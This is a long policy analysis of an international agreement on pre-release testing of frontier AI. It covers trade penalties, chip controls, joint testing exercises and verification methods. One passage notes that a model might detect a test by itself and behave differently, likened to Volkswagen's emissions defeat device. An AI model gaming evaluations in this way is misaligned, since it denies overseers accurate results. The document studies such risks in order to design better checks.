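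Member countries could recognise one another's tests, which would cost much less. A developer whose model passed the common test in one member country could then sell it in all the others without repeating the test. This would save time, which developers in a race value, without giving anyone new dangerous abilities. Companies that sell widely abroad would benefit most, and a developer that mainly gives its weights away would benefit little. Members would have to trust one another's testers, so the common test would need to be strict and members would need to repeat some of one another's tests. Money could still help governments with smaller AI industries, as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries phase out ozone-destroying chemicals.

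Some governments may be reluctant because they think the danger is exaggerated, and changing their minds with evidence could cost less than paying them. If Country 1's $b$ rose from 2 to 3, all four countries could test at 3 without a treaty, and Country 4 would gain 7.5 without paying anybody. The most persuasive evidence would probably come from testing the reluctant country's own models against copies of its own hospital or power networks. Its government could run these tests itself with borrowed methods and would not have to show anyone the results. This arrangement would suit the Chinese and American officials whose dialogue has so far been only an exchange of views.

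## Penalising states that stay outside

Governments have often tried to penalise states for staying outside a treaty instead of making membership more attractive, because a side payment costs the other countries money every year, while a threat that works costs them nothing, since nobody has to carry it out.

### What a penalty has to do

A penalty must be worse for the reluctant state than accepting testing, but it must do so little harm to members that everyone believes they would impose it.

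A more ambitious treaty needs a much bigger penalty, because the penalty must outweigh what a country gains by staying out. Country 1 gains 4.5 by staying out at a standard of 5, and 8 at a standard of 6. Suppose that when two countries stop trading with each other, each loses 2. If Countries 2, 3 and 4 all threaten to stop trading with Country 1, it faces a loss of 6 and does better to accept a standard of 5. If one of them keeps trading, the loss is only 4 and Country 1 stays out.

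Countries 2 and 3 would each gain 1.5 if the threat worked and lose 2 if they had to carry it out, so each should back the threat only if it puts the chance of success above 57 per cent. Country 4 would gain 19.5, so a 10 per cent chance would be enough for it, but it can't impose a large enough penalty by itself. The threat therefore depends on Countries 2 and 3, which care only moderately about the outcome.

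Once a country has refused to join, the others would also do better to resume trade with it, and it knows this. So the most believable penalties are ones that the punishers profit from, or at least don't mind much, such as a ban on imports that compete with their own companies.

Unlike a payment, a penalty that gets Country 1 to join still leaves it worse off than it would have been without any agreement. A country that joined on those terms will probably look for ways to cheat, or leave as soon as the threat weakens.

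### How a trade restriction tips

How much a country loses by staying outside a treaty can depend on how many others have joined. If members refuse to trade with non-members, a country loses nothing by staying out when no one has joined, but loses most of its trade once most of its trading partners have. At some point it is better off joining, even if its government doesn't care about the public good. Barrett developed this argument in the 1990s to explain why trade restrictions could sustain an environmental treaty.

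Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, worked out the tipping point for identical countries. Let $g$ be what a country saves by not contributing to the public good, and $t$ what it loses when its trade with one partner breaks down. If $h$ of the other $n-1$ countries have joined, an outsider loses $th$. A country that joins gives up $g$, and also loses its trade with the countries that are still outside, because they retaliate. Joining pays when

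$$th > g + t\,(n-1-h), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h > \frac{n-1}{2} + \frac{g}{2t}.$$

More than half of the other countries must therefore join before the rest want to follow. The tipping point is higher when trade is worth less compared with the savings from free riding, and there is no tipping point if $t(n-1)$ is smaller than $g$.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students, using two sets of payoffs. The table shows what a player earned in one round.

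| Other players who joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable trade: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Valuable trade: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Less valuable trade: join | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Less valuable trade: stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade is valuable, a player should join if at least three of the four others do, but when it is less valuable, only if all four do. In both cases, nobody joining is also an equilibrium, and staying out is safer for a player who has no idea what the others will do.

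#### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known version of the idea is the "climate club" that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015. Members would charge a common minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated fifteen regions of the world with carbon prices from \$12.50 to \$100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in every region. At \$100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not.

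This matches Country 1's behaviour, since a stricter standard requires a larger penalty. Nordhaus also found that a tariff on only the carbon content of imports was too small to change much, so he recommended a tariff on all goods. A testing agreement that restricted only trade in AI products could also impose too small a penalty.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because all countries would have agreed beforehand to let the club impose its tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise would not be credible, since the fear of retaliation is what keeps countries from raising tariffs. In their model, allowing retaliation always makes joining less attractive. Some clubs that would have attracted everyone then attract nobody, and others survive only if countries coordinate.

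Unlike ordinary sanctions, a small tariff of the kind Nordhaus proposes can benefit a large economy that imposes it, because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost by cutting their prices. Members would therefore have a reason to keep the tariff even if no other states joined, at least as long as nobody retaliated.

#### What happened in the laboratory

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups first played five rounds in which trade and the public good were separate. They then voted four times on whether to link the two, and played five rounds after each vote. In some groups, one player's vote was enough to impose the linked game on everybody. In others, linking needed three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was less valuable, and the players who voted for it then had to contribute. Each version had twenty groups.

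When trade was valuable, groups did fairly well whether linking needed one vote or four. Nineteen of the twenty one-vote groups tried linking, and fifteen of those coordinated very successfully. When trade was less valuable, the two voting rules produced very different results. All twenty one-vote groups tried linking, but fewer than half succeeded. The one-vote groups' average earnings fell from 11.3 tokens a round before the link to 10.8 right after the first vote. Three quarters of the four-vote groups tried linking, and those groups coordinated successfully.

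In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed after a single player's vote either kept failing or gave up on the link. Groups that had not yet collected enough votes lost nothing by waiting, and many linked later.

Another version of the game, which required a majority vote but left everyone free to contribute or not, did no better than letting one player decide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, concluded that success requires both majority agreement and a commitment that binds the majority. For a testing treaty, this suggests that penalties should start only once enough states have ratified to pass the tipping point, and that the states imposing them should already be bound to test their own models. A single government threatening others is like the player who decides alone.

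### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main evidence that trade restrictions can work in this way. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which people used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The treaty took effect in January 1989, after at least eleven states accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members could escape the restrictions by showing that they were meeting the treaty's limits.

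The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked well as a penalty. A country without its own CFC factories lost its supply if it stayed out, and one that exported refrigerators lost its customers in member countries. Members gave up little, because they were phasing out CFCs anyway and their chemical companies hoped to sell the substitutes. The restrictions also protected members by removing the reason for companies to move CFC factories to countries outside the treaty.

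China and India were harder to persuade, since both made their own CFCs and had large home markets. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. In London in 1990, the members created a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries that switched to substitutes. They set aside \$160 million for the first three years, and another \$80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent roughly \$4 billion. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet the limits.

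In 2009 the protocol became the first United Nations treaty that every member state had ratified. Both the trade restrictions and the fund helped, though probably with different countries. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a statistical study by Ulrich Wagner, who found that, because of the trade restrictions, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. This is what the tipping argument predicts. South Korea, whose industries sold refrigerators and cars to members, had a strong reason to join and did so in 1992. The money and the extra time more plausibly explain why China and India joined, since both had made help a condition of joining and could have managed without importing CFCs.

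Neither measure was used on especially reluctant countries. By the late 1980s scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica, and substitutes for CFCs were becoming available. The US government had calculated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs for the United States even if no other country followed. *Earth stewardship*, a review of environmental policy, credits the threat to trade only "in part" for the treaty's success, which seems right.

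The fund and the penalties also arrived at about the same time, so nobody can tell how either would have done alone. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* used a computer model and found that rewards worked best while few players cooperated, and that punishment became useful once cooperation had spread. When punishment alone wasn't enough, the best policy was to start with rewards and switch to punishment later. This fits the tipping argument, since a few punishers can't do much. For AI, it suggests paying the first reluctant states to join and penalising the last ones that stay outside.

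The Montreal Protocol controlled CFCs, a physical substance that members could stop at the border. CFCs leak and run out, so outsiders needed new supplies. The ozone layer is also closer to a summation good, meaning that its protection depends on the total of all countries' efforts. If a small country had refused to join, the members would still have saved most of the ozone layer, whereas a testing agreement could lose most of its value if one state stayed out.

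### The Financial Action Task Force

Governments can leave the punishment to others. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about forty members but no treaty, and it cannot fine anyone. Its assessors examine countries' laws, and since 2010 it has regularly published the names of those that fall short. Its "grey list" contains countries that have promised to fix the problems on a timetable. Its "black list" contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, which FATF urges everyone to deal with cautiously or not at all.

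Most of the damage to grey-listed countries comes from private banks. Banks risk heavy fines at home for handling dirty money, so they ask more questions about customers from a listed country, charge them more or stop serving them. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The banks impose this large penalty out of self-interest, at almost no cost to the governments behind the list.

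In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) and earlier articles, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF required. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance, which suggests that the pressure came through the market. FATF gave Thailand, one of Morse's cases, a harsher listing in 2012. Thailand passed a new law on terrorist financing the following year, and FATF then removed it from the list. Some listed countries might have changed their laws anyway, since a country on the grey list has already promised to reform. But that doesn't easily explain why the countries more dependent on international finance moved faster.

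Critics reply that governments pass the laws and then don't apply them. FATF's own findings partly support this view. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of assessed countries had adequate rules on paper, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but many did much worse at using those rules to catch offenders. Assessors can read a law quickly, but it takes years to find out whether prosecutors use it. In a large field experiment, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, which has never been on the grey list, were more willing to skip the identity checks than firms in well-known tax havens.

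A testing agreement could fail in the same way if it listed countries according to their laws, because a government could require tests but appoint a regulator with four employees and let developers grade their own models. The list would therefore have to depend on evidence from actual tests, such as whether a second institute got the same results.

Listing works best on middle-sized economies that want foreign business. The United Arab Emirates, for example, was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and increased its inspections and fines to get off it. This is encouraging because an AI developer might move to the Emirates. Iran and North Korea, which other sanctions had already cut off from most banks, had much less to lose and have changed little.

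Penalties on a state often harm people who have done nothing wrong. Banks sometimes find it cheaper to drop all of a country's customers than to check each one, and money-transfer firms that serve poor families abroad have lost their accounts as a result.

### Which penalties could work for AI

Members of a testing agreement could punish an outsider in at least four ways.

| Penalty | Cost to the holdout | Cost to those who impose it | Who else it hurts |
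|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell advanced chips | High if it can't make its own, but slow to take effect | Lost sales, and more demand for rival chips | Hospitals, universities and companies that use the chips |
| Refusing to rent out cloud computing | Quick, unless another provider steps in | Lost rentals | Few people, if it targets single developers |
| Closing markets to a developer's services | High for companies that sell abroad, low for those that give weights away | Higher prices for members' customers | Businesses that depend on the services |
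| Making websites and companies liable for hosting untested weights | Fewer users and less prestige for the developer | Legal costs for members' own companies | Researchers and defenders who use open models |

Penalising a state after a developer there releases a model's weights can discourage further releases, but it can't undo that one. An embargo works by cutting off a supply, such as spare parts for an airline. Anyone who has downloaded the weights needs nothing more from the developer or its country, and can copy the files for others at almost no cost. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but an attacker can rent it from an ordinary company in a member state, which may not know what the customer is running.

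To be deterred, a state has to know about the penalty in advance, and the penalty has to last long enough to matter. A government might accept three months of restrictions in return for the prestige of the world's best open model, but it would think harder about restrictions that lasted through the next generation of models.

#### Chips

Cutting off a state's supply of advanced AI chips is the most promising penalty because the state couldn't prepare for it by hoarding them. Technical progress makes an old stock of chips uncompetitive within a few years, or even months. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to states with certified regulation of frontier AI. A new international agency would set the requirements and check compliance, and a state that lost its certificate could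 earn it back.

Few countries would need to enforce this rule, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control nearly all the critical steps in the chip supply chain. They could also keep the restriction narrow, since by Belfield's figures it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Belfield expects these states to cooperate because they would not want a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules.

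The proposal is similar to the aviation ratings, except that the states imposing the penalty withhold chips instead of access to a market. It would be suited to use against countries that import chips to build data centres. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that could resent it. It would also encourage smuggling and, like the nuclear treaty, divide the world into states that may have a technology and those that may not.

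China has less to fear from a chip cut-off because the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to it in October 2022, years before there was any testing agreement. Washington can't threaten to impose restrictions that are already in place, so it could only offer to relax them if China met the standard. Belfield sees this as a strength of the proposal because it would give China a way out of the controls, which it doesn't have now.

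The offer will be worth less as China makes more of its own chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the American controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but that Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Each new threat gives Chinese developers another reason to buy domestic chips, even if those are worse, and the added sales pay for better ones. The chip penalty therefore weakens each time members use it.

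#### The supply-chain accord of November 2026

The countries that could enforce a chip rule have begun to organise, although for a different purpose. On 15 November 2026 the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described it as a nine-government effort, but the State Department lists ten governments, including Singapore. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reported that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days.

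Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to identify and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The technology includes goods, software and knowledge that could give a hostile state a military advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories also planned five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, and called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protections. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

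A testing agreement could in principle use this coalition to enforce its standard. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries in the wider initiative, plus Taiwan and the European Union, a group that includes all the main chip producers. But Bean also reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its members have endorsed a policy that does not favour compulsory tests. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration that puts growth ahead of strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The signatories would be reluctant to refuse chips to other countries for regulating too little.

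The United States may also be less willing than before to give up chip sales. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors and cares more about keeping its lead and expanding its markets. It would lose some of those markets if it cut off chip sales.

#### Cloud services, markets and hosting

Members can use cloud services to penalise a single developer. A provider can end the developer's access in a day, without affecting anyone else in the country, and restore it when the developer submits its model for testing. But the developer can move to another provider, so the penalty works only if nearly all the large providers take part. Chinese cloud companies, which operate in many countries, would have little reason to take part.

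Closing a market penalises some developers more than others. A company that sells access to a closed model would lose its customers in that market. An open-weight developer would lose its income there from running its own models as a service, but other companies could still run the same weights and sell the results. Chinese developers have gained market share abroad through low prices, so the restriction would also raise costs for members' own businesses. A penalty limited to AI services would probably have the same weakness as Nordhaus's tariff on carbon content.

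Members could close part of this gap by making domestic companies legally responsible for hosting or selling access to untested weights. In the European Union, a hosting website is generally not liable for illegal material until it knows about it. An official list of untested models would provide that knowledge, much as FATF's list warns banks. Insurers and large customers might then avoid the models without being ordered to.

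The rule would make untested models less convenient and less profitable, but a determined attacker would download them from elsewhere. Most of the inconvenience would fall on people in member states, including security teams that use open models for defence. The rule is therefore worth having only if the lost business discourages developers from skipping the tests.

### China's draft export controls

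China is preparing export controls of its own, which could help a testing agreement or help China resist one. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export it would ban or restrict. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It also covers companies that deploy models containing restricted technology abroad.

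Exporters had to register some transfers from the day of publication, although the public had until 15 November to comment. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, which is one of the dangers a testing agreement would address.

AsiaOne reports that China's draft controls exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and any technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licences. The final rules will have to settle whether a developer needs a licence before publishing a model's weights. If so, China could require a test at that point. If not, developers could escape the controls by publishing their weights, and the rules would favour the most dangerous kind of release.

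In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If China withheld the weights of its best models from other countries to preserve an advantage, those countries would get some of the protection that a testing agreement is meant to provide, even without an agreement.

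The ministry describes the list as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list still gives China more ways to retaliate. The United States and China have already traded export restrictions. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. Less than two weeks later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips, cars and weapons. In November both sides suspended these measures for a year.

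### Do penalties make the race worse?

Retaliation is the main reason to doubt that penalties would increase testing. A country that expects its rivals to cut it off has more reason to want the strongest models quickly, and less reason to delay them for tests. China's official press already describes American coalitions as attempts to cut China off. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has done little to ease that suspicion. He called for "comprehensive victory" in the AI race in remarks that the Hudson Institute published.

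The race model shows how much damage this could do. With $k = 1$, the four countries test at 1 without an agreement and their total payoff is 18. Suppose a failed penalty raised $k$ to 2. Country 1 would then stop testing, the others would follow, and the total would fall to 0. A successful penalty would raise the total to 50. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the penalty would be worth trying only if it had more than a 36 per cent chance of success, before counting the lost trade.

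The effect on $k$ is a guess, and recent events are mixed evidence. The San Francisco Declaration came only days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it didn't prevent their agreement on military uses of AI. The two governments also set up their AI dialogue while the chip controls were in force. So rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation, although neither agreement required anyone to slow down a release.

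The objection is weaker for smaller states. A small country that wanted to host an untested developer couldn't start an AI race if members threatened to withhold chips, and the cases of Thailand and the Emirates suggest it would probably change its rules. The threat would also look less like a weapon against China if Chinese companies could qualify for certification on the same terms as American ones. That would require the United States to accept the standard for its own open models too.

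The United States and China can probably deter each other from cutting tests more effectively by threatening to match any cut than by restricting trade. When identical countries race, one that cuts its tests gains only until the others follow, so it would not cut if it expected them to follow at once. The threat is credible because the others do better by matching the cut than by testing as before. But it works only if each government can see fairly quickly what the other's developers have stopped testing.

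## Checking compliance and preparing for an untested release

A government can match a rival's cut in testing only if it notices the cut, so members need ways to check on one another. For each release they have to confirm that a test took place, that the developer released the model it had tested, and that the testers reported the result truthfully.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can measure physical objects, while no instrument can detect a model's dangerous abilities from its weights. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example of such a measurement from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation.

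### Matching the test to the release

Anyone who downloads published weights can easily confirm that they are the ones testers examined. The testers run the file through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and include it in their report. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so the downloader can run the same formula and compare the results.

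Outsiders can't check a closed model in this way, and its developer may update it often. A treaty would have to specify how large an update must be to require a new test. The rule could not depend on the initial training run, because further training can add dangerous abilities, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A product can also pass a test because somebody prepared it for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and in 2015 American regulators accused the company of selling cars with emissions up to 40 times the legal limit. A developer could likewise submit a weaker version of a model than the one it planned to sell. A model might also detect a test by itself, which is one reason UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*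 recommends realistic tasks.

The simplest check on truthfulness is for another member's institute to repeat a random sample of tests. If the institute repeated one test in five, a country that falsified three results would have about a 49 per cent chance of getting caught, since $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. But this works only if two honest institutes get the same result from the same model.

### What the joint exercises found

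The testing institutes have run three exercises that show how hard this is. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second, which looked at whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which covered AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, and China has taken part in none.

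In one half of the third exercise, testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. People and two other AI models graded the results. The AI graders disagreed with the people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on AI graders to save time could therefore pass a model that a more careful institute would fail.

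In the other half, testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open models through hacking tasks and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt barely improved results. Making the answers more random lowered one model's score but hardly affected the other's. The models had run into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

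These are ordinary mistakes by honest testers, but they could look like cheating to outsiders. Suppose members repeat 100 tests, two of which had falsified results. If a repeat raises an alarm for 90 per cent of falsified results and 10 per cent of honest ones, there will be about twelve alarms, of which only about two will be genuine. A government accused on that evidence could plausibly blame the method. The institutes can reduce false alarms by using the same software and settings and by keeping full transcripts. They took a step in that direction at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

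### What each check gives away

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the two countries could cooperate on more shared risks if each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. Negotiators would first have to turn broad goals such as "we test thoroughly" into checkable claims such as "this model had ten attempts at each task in the common hacking test".

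Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches. Broadly, oversight relies on people who examine records and models, proof on technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres where models run. They say the methods vary in maturity and that governments and companies would have to help test them, so the paper is a basis for talks, not a finished scheme.

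They also draw on past cooperation, and probably the closest precedent is the contact between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists. According to the American Foreign Service Association, a Chinese physicist arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. The Americans shared what they knew about tracking nuclear material and monitoring arms control. What the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely.

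Rivals can evidently let each other's experts into very secret sites, but a host should expect the visitors to learn more than the visit requires. Political trouble can also end such contacts, as it did in the late 1990s, when American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs.

| Check | What members could confirm | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting evaluators | That a test took place, and its result | The host's unreleased abilities, and the visitors' own test tasks |
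| Records of computing use | That a large training run or a long test happened | The size and timing of a developer's projects |
| Location checks on chips | Where the chips are | Little else |
| Special processors that record a chip's work | What the chip has computed | Possibly a hidden way in for whoever designed the processor |
| Testing published weights | What the released model can do | Nothing about the model, since it is already public |

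Visiting evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a government's hacking tests show which attacks it knows about. The United States classifies its benchmarks for this kind of reason. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes testing in a data centre that both sides have inspected. The developer would load the model, the evaluators would load the tasks, and the computers would release only the agreed results. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes a planned comparison of how the United States and China review their models. The comparison could begin with published models and unclassified tests, where neither side risks much.

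Even companies from the same country find this difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

#### Computing records and chips

Computing power is easier to monitor than software because frontier models need so much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes ten ways to detect secret training runs and data centres. Some, such as satellite images, need little or no help from the suspected country, while others need its permission or special rules for chips.

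Monitors cannot yet be sure of finding a small data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which found that outsiders can detect a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It warns that nobody knows how small a site they could detect, and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. At a third of their top speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about five weeks to reach the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and nearly a year to reach $10^{26}$. A state could therefore use a site near the limit of what outsiders can detect to train a model that needs testing.

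This gap would be more serious for a treaty that limits training. Under a treaty on testing before release, a hidden model breaks no rule until its developer releases it, and then everybody knows it exists. Computing records mainly help show that a developer spent as much effort on a test as it reported.

A chip can also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends such checks for export controls, where they could also serve as a trial for later AI agreements, but notes that they only detect violations, which somebody must then investigate. Such checks are needed. In November EconoTimes carried a report that Nvidia chips worth at least \$7.5 billion had reached Chinese companies through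 a single network.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would go further and add a processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had computed. Rival blocs might fear a hidden flaw in the design, so each could build its own processor for the chip, which would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of chips. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. But the chips in use today lack such processors, and Aarne and Petrie concede that a chip can't easily detect misuse, which depends on what people do with the output.

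### Open and closed models need different checks

In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, the United States and the Soviet Union had one remaining disagreement about a ban on all nuclear tests, which was how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory. The Soviet Union offered up to three, and the United States wanted at least seven. That summer they agreed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but not tests underground. A treaty banning all tests came only in 1996.

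Publishing a model's weights is like testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, because everybody can see it. Any institute can download the model and measure its abilities without permission. AISI and CAISI both did this with GLM-5.2 about a month after its release. So a country that releases a dangerous open model untested can expect others to find out within weeks, but nobody can undo the release.

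Unlike a model with published weights, a closed model can be withdrawn by its developer after a bad result. But outsiders can examine it only as customers, through the developer's filters, and the developer can block their accounts. An agreement that covered only published weights would be the easiest to check, but it would mostly affect Chinese companies. Including closed models would require inspections, mostly of American companies. A treaty covering both would require concessions from both sides, which may make it easier to negotiate than a treaty covering only one.

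Neither checking compliance nor preparing for an untested release requires perfect verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) uses arms control to argue that good verification lets countries avoid planning for the worst case, and that experts should do the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. In 1976, seismologists began designing a system to monitor a nuclear test ban, twenty years before the treaty existed. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts to start the same work for AI.

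### How much the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie show in a simple model why imperfect checks can be enough. Two rival powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If one secretly breaks it, the other leaves as soon as it finds out and they race. Winning the race is worth $U$, while losing it, or a catastrophe that harms both, is worth 0. If $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe and $w$ is the chance that the first defector wins when there is none, neither side gains by defecting as long as

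$$U\,(1-p)\,w < 1.$$

Aarne and Petrie suggest that $U$ is at most 1.5 and $p$ at least 10 per cent. The agreement then holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. That chance would be 50 per cent without a head start, so the defector would need a large lead. If its rival discovers the breach within weeks, the defector won't have time to build one.

If the value of winning, $U$, is 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, so even a small lead would make defection worthwhile. If $p$ also rises to a third, the limit returns to 75 per cent. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as no better than a catastrophe makes agreements look too stable. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, their original limit of 74 per cent would fall to 68 per cent.

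The model also helps in choosing between chips that block prohibited uses and chips that only report how they are used. If one side found a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips would stay locked while the first side moved ahead. When chips only report, the rival can respond at once, but the agreement can also collapse very quickly because both sides have unrestricted computers ready to use.

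A testing agreement has one advantage over the broader treaties Aarne and Petrie had in mind. Skipping a 30-day test gains a developer about 30 days, which is unlikely to decide a race. Similarly, an article in War on the Rocks argues that if the United States and China agreed to declare large training runs, the advance warning would suit both sides as long as neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. But the article also acknowledges that a large enough lead might be decisive, and a government that believed this would have more reason to hide what it was doing.

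Early detection also deters the cheating that payments can encourage. Suppose Country 1 accepts a standard of 5 and an equal share of the surplus, which gives it a payoff of 3.06 a year. If it takes the money and secretly tests at 2, it gets 4.5 more each year until the others notice. If the agreement then ends for good, its payoff falls to 2 a year. In a five-year agreement, Country 1 gains from cheating from the start only if it goes unnoticed for more than about eleven months.

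An untested open-weight release would be detected within weeks, so the deterrent should be strong. But it works only on governments that weigh the consequences, and would not stop a developer that misjudges its model or thieves who publish stolen weights.

### How much warning defenders would have

Members should therefore prepare for a dangerous model that gets out anyway. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which can serve as warning time. AISI describes this gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. Whether four months is enough depends on how fast organisations repair their systems.

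Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* tracks how quickly organisations fix flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers. According to the 2024 edition, they took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of these flaws. About a fifth were still open after six months, and 8 per cent after a year. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in firewalls and similar devices that connect a network to the internet, and found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of them within the year.

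Finding flaws and writing patches also takes up warning time. If that takes two months, organisations have between two and five months left to install the patches. Based on Verizon's figures, nearly half of the flaws would still be open after two months, and more than a fifth after five. Attackers look for unpatched systems, so an average patching time that seems fast offers little reassurance.

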